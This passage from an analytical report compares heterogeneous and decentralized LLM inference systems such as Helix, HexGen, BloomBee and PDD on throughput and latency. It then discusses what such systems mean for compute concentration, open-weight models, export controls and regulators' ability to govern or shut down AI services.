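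The other baseline, separate pipelines, builds one pipeline from each type of GPU. A sensible operator might do this without special software, so it is the more important comparison.

Helix achieved 1.7 to 2.1 times the throughput of its baselines where mixing GPU types helped. For Llama 30B, a smaller model that fits on each type of GPU separately, Helix's advantage over separate pipelines was only 4% to 14%.

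Memory explains most of this difference. The GPUs of each type have 160 to 192 GB in total, and Llama 30B needs about 65 GB, which leaves plenty of room for KV caches. Llama-2 70B leaves only 20 GB on the A100s, the fastest GPUs in the cluster. Mixing GPU types frees memory on the A100s by moving some layers to other machines.

Jeong and colleagues found the same pattern on 24 rented L4, A10G and L40S cards. They compared their own planner, ShuntServe, with vLLM running a separate pipeline on each GPU type, but did not test Helix. For a 70-billion-parameter model, ShuntServe's mixed pipelines handled 1.43 times as many requests as vLLM. For a 32-billion-parameter model, ShuntServe handled only 1.05 times as many, and its plan did not mix GPU types within a pipeline. HexGen did mix them, and was slower than vLLM on that model. An operator whose model fits comfortably on each type of GPU therefore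 has little reason to install a system like Helix.

### The simulated results

The best-known figures for Helix are up to 3.3 times the throughput, up to 66% lower prefill latency and up to 24% lower decode latency. Mei and colleagues got these figures by simulating two setups that they did not build. One spreads the 24 machines over three regions, connected by links of 100 megabits per second with a 50-millisecond delay. The other is the 42-machine cluster that Coral later reused.

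The simulator's error was under 5% relative to the real machines, but those machines were all in one region. The check therefore supports the simulator's model of GPUs and queues much more than its model of long-distance links, where bandwidth fluctuates and packets get lost. The paper includes no real run of Helix across regions, so its case for dispersed hardware depends on the simulation.

Latency also rose in some comparisons. The solver maximizes only throughput, so it uses slow GPUs and extra stages whenever they add tokens per second. *Coral* reports median latencies for Helix on the 42-machine cluster of 2.09 seconds for prefill and 0.73 seconds per token in decode. At that rate, a 232-token answer takes almost three minutes, which would be fine for summarizing documents overnight but too slow for most chatbot users.

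Coral also rules out pipelines that cross regions, arguing that delays of 10 to more than 100 milliseconds make them inefficient. This is a change of approach for some of the people behind it, who simulated such pipelines for Helix.

### A test across North America

Another team has since run Helix over the public internet. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents BloomBee, an extension of Petals for slow networks. The team ran Llama 30B on three GPUs, one each in California, New Jersey and Canada. Petals produced 89 tokens per second, Helix 66 and BloomBee 108.

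They also slowed the links inside a single cluster to imitate worse connections. At 20 megabits per second, BloomBee produced 67 tokens per second, 1.76 times the rate of Petals and 1.46 times that of Helix. These ratios imply about 38 tokens per second for Petals and about 46 for Helix, so Helix was faster here, whereas Petals was faster in the test across North America.

BloomBee's main technique is to divide a batch of requests into smaller batches, so that a GPU can work on one while the network carries another. It also compresses the activations losslessly, from 416 KB to 313 KB for a batch of 32 requests. At 20 megabits per second, the two techniques together raised its throughput by 76%. Neither conflicts with Helix's way of placing layers, so a future system could combine all three.

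A three-GPU test provides very little evidence about planning by maximum flow. When the model is spread over three machines in a row, there are no alternative paths, and the planner can only adjust how many layers each machine holds. The flow calculation also shows that bandwidth did not limit Helix's speed. Activations for this model take about 13 KB per token, so even the slowest of the three connections, at 280 megabits per second, could carry more than 2,600 tokens per second, while Helix produced 66. The more likely limits are network delay, too few requests in progress to hide it, and the efficiency of the software.

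The comparison on faster links also points to the software. When the connection dropped from 45 gigabits to 500 megabits per second, BloomBee with all its special techniques switched off slowed only from 104 to 102 tokens per second, while Helix slowed from 98 to 77. Chen and colleagues don't explain this difference, and it is hard to know how carefully they tuned a competitor's research code. They also describe the hardware in the North American test inconsistently, with an A100 and two RTX 4090s in the text but an A100 and two newer RTX 5090s in a table. Helix's existing software may perform poorly over the internet, but these results don't show whether its plans are any good there.

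Machines on the internet also fail or leave, and Helix's shared paths make each loss more disruptive. In the three-machine example, A is on every path, so losing it stops the whole service. Jeong and colleagues criticize Helix and HexGen for this overlap and assign each rented machine to only one pipeline, so a loss affects only the requests in that pipeline. Amazon gives two minutes' notice before it takes back a spot instance. Within that time, Helix would have to replace the missing layers using a quick and possibly poor plan, or interrupt the requests that depended on them.

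## What decentralized inference changes about compute concentration and governance

Supporters of decentralized inference hope it will reduce a few large companies' control over AI, and some governance researchers fear it will put AI beyond regulators' reach. Both claims combine several questions that are better taken separately, in this order: who controls the pool of GPUs, which kind of concentration it might reduce, which models it can run, and which rules it affects.

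### Who controls the pool

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two arrangements that policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, one organization coordinates work across distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralized training, a community supplies the GPUs and works without central coordination. The paper's example is INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion parameters that contributors trained over the internet. It adds that no training protocol was fully decentralized yet.

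The distinction is just as useful for inference, but the technical evidence from training applies less well. During training, copies of a model must regularly merge what they have learned, and new methods have cut the network traffic this requires, often by a factor of 500. Copies that only answer requests have nothing to merge, so they were always easier to disperse.

HexGen and Helix spread hardware across locations, but one operator still controls the system by running the coordinator. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) call both systems "inherently centralized" and propose WWW.Serve, a network in which anonymous GPU owners trade requests without a coordinator. Owners earn credits by answering other people's requests and spend them to offload their own. A few requests go to two owners at once. Other participants compare the answers, and the owner who gave the worse one loses credits. In tests,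 the network performed about as well as a central scheduler.

WWW.Serve forwards whole requests, so each owner must be able to run a complete model. HexGen and Helix let small GPUs share a large model, but they need a central operator. Petals let GPUs share a model without a central operator, but it was slow.

Even specialists blur the distinction. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists both Petals and Together AI as examples of decentralized inference networks, but Together AI is a company with its own cloud service, so a regulator who objects to something on it can contact the company.

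### Which concentration it might reduce

Chip design is the most concentrated level. According to the research group Epoch AI, chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei provide the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI compute. The HexGen and Helix teams used only Nvidia GPUs, so their results have little bearing on Nvidia's position. Mixing chips from different vendors might weaken that position. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PDD*, benchmarked chips from five unnamed vendors against H100s. One chip had 81% of the H100's throughput in prefill and 210% in decode, so an operator could use it for decode and keep Nvidia GPUs for prefill. Another had only 3.5% of the H100's throughput in decode.

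Ownership of the chips is also becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held roughly a quarter. These estimates rely on company disclosures and analysts' figures, and cover data-centre chips, not the gaming cards that volunteers own.

The companies that use AI chips don't always own them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies. One researcher's best guess, published by Epoch AI, is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation.

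It would take an enormous number of volunteers to change these shares. Folding@home, which runs protein research on volunteers' home computers, had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak, according to Kryś and colleagues. Even if each had matched an H100, which they did not, together they would make up less than 2% of the 16 million.

The argument for democratization usually starts from this imbalance. Toth and Oprisa (2026) write in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* that "whoever controls the largest clusters controls the frontier". Their start-up, Spheroid Labs, wants many small machines to share the work instead. But the savings from mixing GPUs are modest next to the spending of the largest companies. In the fairest cost comparison by Jiang and colleagues, mixed fleets gave 20% or 25% more throughput for the same money. Chen (2026) reports in *Hyperscale capex dollar is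 buying less Nvidia* that the five largest cloud operators spent $181.5 billion on property and equipment in the June quarter of 2026, 87% more than a year earlier.

Large operators can use the same techniques too. PDD, built by a team from the company Infinigence-AI and three Chinese universities, connects a data centre with 344 H100s to a distant one with 256 H200s, a related GPU with faster memory. The H100s handle prefill and the H200s handle most of the decode. The KV cache for a long prompt can take 20 seconds to cross the 20-gigabit link, so PDD starts the answer on a few H100s at the first site while the cache is in transit. The second site then takes over. For the part of the answer already produced, it receives only the tokens and recomputes their cache entries.

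With this head start, 90% of requests received their first token within 9.8 seconds, down from 18.3. PDD handled 11.5 requests per second, compared with 9.0 for 704 H100s in one place, and produced up to 37.5% more per unit of cost. Some of that gain probably comes from the H200s themselves. Wang and colleagues did not test a site with only H200s, which would have been a useful comparison.

PDD spreads out the hardware but leaves one operator in control. At the H100 price given earlier, its 600 GPUs would cost at least $15 million. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest cloud companies to keep their lead because they can quickly adopt any decentralized method that works.

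Mid-sized operators, such as the sovereign AI initiatives that Yao and colleagues describe, are more likely to benefit. They could bring new competition to model serving without changing who owns most chips. This is a forecast, since tests of these serving systems measure throughput, not market share.

### Which models it can run

Llama-2 70B, the main test model for HexGen and Helix, is small by late-2026 standards. Wang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4-pro, a large Chinese open-weight model, needs at least three machines with eight H100s each. Those 24 GPUs have 1,920 GB of memory in total. Wang and colleagues don't give the model's parameter count, but by the half-memory rule, a busy service would need a larger pool if the parameters took up more than 960 GB.

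HexGen's 58 GPUs had 1,872 GB of memory in total. They held twelve replicas of Llama-2 70B but would hold only about one of DeepSeek-V4-pro, which would be spread across all four regions. The 24 machines in the real Helix test had 544 GB, far too little for even one replica of DeepSeek-V4-pro.

Reaching 1,920 GB would take 80 gaming cards with 24 GB each. If each card sat in a different home and they formed one pipeline, with 10 milliseconds between consecutive cards, network delay alone would add 0.8 seconds per token, or more than 13 minutes for a 1,000-token answer. Stronger compression would reduce the number of cards needed, as it did for Petals, and putting several cards in each home would reduce the number of network hops.

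BlockTrain avoids most of this delay by producing a whole passage in one trip through the machines instead of one token per trip. Toth and Oprisa used it to serve a 75.8-billion-parameter model from three machines on the public internet. But that test measured serving speed, and the models in their training experiments only learned to predict Wikipedia text byte by byte. BlockTrain also works only with models trained specially for it, so it cannot speed up DeepSeek-V4-pro.

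Serving a closed model on GPUs with many different owners could expose its weights. Each GPU must hold the layers it runs in usable form, so the machine's owner could ordinarily copy them. If enough owners combined their copies, they would have the whole model, and its developer could not take it back. OpenAI and Anthropic already run their models on other companies' hardware, but under contracts with a few cloud providers they can identify and sue.

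Trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a chip that keep data hidden even from the machine's owner, could change this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes one in the H100 but reports that current versions don't support work spread over several GPUs. Researchers have also repeatedly broken similar protections on ordinary processors. For now, a pool of strangers' machines is realistically limited to open-weight models, so it depends on developers continuing to release them.

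### If each answer needs far more computing

Open-weight models may become less important. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) considers a hypothetical scenario in which training stalls near the level of GPT-4 and developers gain new abilities by using much more computing power for each answer. Downloading the weights would then save a user little, because most of the cost would come from running the model.

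Cheaper pooled GPUs would lower that cost, but this would weaken the argument only slightly. Ord's rule of thumb is that multiplying inference compute by 10 is worth about as much as multiplying training compute by 10^0.7, or 5. Suppose a pool doubles the output a user gets for the same money, about what Helix achieved in its best comparisons. The user can then use twice as much compute on each answer, which is worth about 2^0.7, or 1.6, times the training compute. With the 20% to 25% gain from the cost study, the figure is about 1.15. In Ord's scenario inference grows a hundredfold, so a user whose costs had halved would still pay fifty times as much per answer.

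General progress in inference is also lowering costs. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute produced about 1.8 times as much as a year earlier. This gain is close to Helix's advantage over its baselines, and large operators benefit from it too.

How the extra computing is used matters more than its price. Some models reason step by step for thousands of tokens before they answer. At the 0.73 seconds per token that *Coral* reports for Helix on its largest simulated cluster, 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take about two hours. Other methods make many separate attempts and keep the best. These attempts can run in parallel on different replicas, so a slow pool with high throughput suits them well. Cheap pooled GPUs are therefore a good objection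 to Ord's argument when answers are easy to check, as in some mathematics and programming, but a poor one when the model needs a long chain of reasoning.

Ord also expects heavy inference to reduce the need for enormous single data centres, because operators can spread inference over many sites more easily than training. That would favour dispersed hardware even if open-weight models lost importance.

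### Which rules reach it

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the government revoked it in January 2025. The UK relies mainly on voluntary testing. Ansari compares the thresholds in these three places and finds that none creates a duty based on inference, but does not cover US state laws.

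Serving an open-weight model from a pool doesn't change how much computing went into training it, so the model stays on the same side of the threshold. Ord identifies a larger gap, which is that more inference can make up for less training. By the same rule of thumb, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations could perform like one trained with nearly 10²⁷ if each answer used 10,000 times as much inference. A pool could supply some of that inference, but so could any cloud provider, so the gap would exist without HexGen or Helix.

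**Export controls.** As of April 2026, US rules restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China based on each chip's performance. Ansari points out that the rules rest on the assumption that buyers cannot get equivalent computing power by combining weaker chips, and include no way to check this. HexGen and Helix make that assumption somewhat less reliable by making weaker chips more useful for inference, but a better planner cannot add memory or arithmetic speed to the chips a buyer has. Kryś and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about training and expect export controls to remain relevant. They suggest also basing the controls partly on memory bandwidth, which limits decode.

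The revoked US order also required cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. Its reporting rule for computing clusters started at 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s, so HexGen's 58 GPUs would have been far below the threshold. If a government brought identity checks back, they would work well for HexGen and Helix, because the operator of a pool of rented GPUs is a paying customer with an account. But each provider would see only its own part of a pool that spans several companies, and none would see machines in people's homes.

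Authorities can find a very large data centre by its electricity use or its heat. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that Epoch AI counted more than 60 such sites, with about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. The share is rough because some of the sites are still under construction, but it suggests that watching only these sites would miss most AI compute even if nobody used decentralized inference. Regulators can find a public service more easily than its hardware because users have to be able to reach it, but they have no such lead when someone runs a private model on their own computer.

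Switching off the coordinator stops new requests to HexGen or Helix. A network without a coordinator has no equivalent switch, and Kryś and colleagues warn that it might leave regulators with nobody to hold accountable. Shutting down any of these networks would still leave copies of the open weights on the machines that downloaded them. The main limit on using those copies would then be access to enough GPUs, so pooling GPUs matters more for shutdown than for training thresholds.

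### What regulators could fall back on

Ansari has rated the readiness of 20 ways of governing inference and 20 ways of governing hardware. Fifteen of the inference measures, including usage records, rate limits and account suspension, rely on technology that major AI providers already sell. These measures also matter to countries without large training clusters, which have little power over AI except where people use it.

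Most of these measures need a cooperative provider. Ansari judges 13 of the 20 adequate against an unsophisticated user, but none against a state that runs its own servers. The ratings are one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

When there is no provider between the user and the model, Ansari falls back on governing the chips. The table gives the two papers' readiness ratings for the most relevant measures, and the last two columns apply them to the systems described above.

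| Measure | Readiness | HexGen or Helix on rented GPUs | Volunteer network without a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending a cloud account | Available now | Stops the pool, or the part at that provider | No effect on home machines |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Identify the operator | No effect on home machines |
| Export controls | In force | Limit the supply of new chips | Limit the supply of new chips |
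| Checking a chip's location remotely | Near-term | Possible on chips that support it | Possible on chips that support it |
| Off-switch built into the chip | Needs research | Future chips only | Future chips only |

The measures that could reach a volunteer network, such as controls built into chips, would also take the longest to introduce. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop these controls, then four more years before enough of the new chips are in use. Another proposal, limiting the bandwidth between chips, would do little to restrict pipelines that already run over ordinary internet links.

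New chip controls would reach mixed pools later than most other systems, because much of the pools' appeal is that they can use older, cheaper GPUs. Helix ran partly on T4s, which Nvidia introduced in 2018, so off-switches built into future chips won't affect them. But a T4 has only 16 GB of memory, and it would take 120 of them to match the memory of the 24 H100s that DeepSeek-V4-pro needs. As models grow, the GPUs that escape these controls become less able to run the largest ones.
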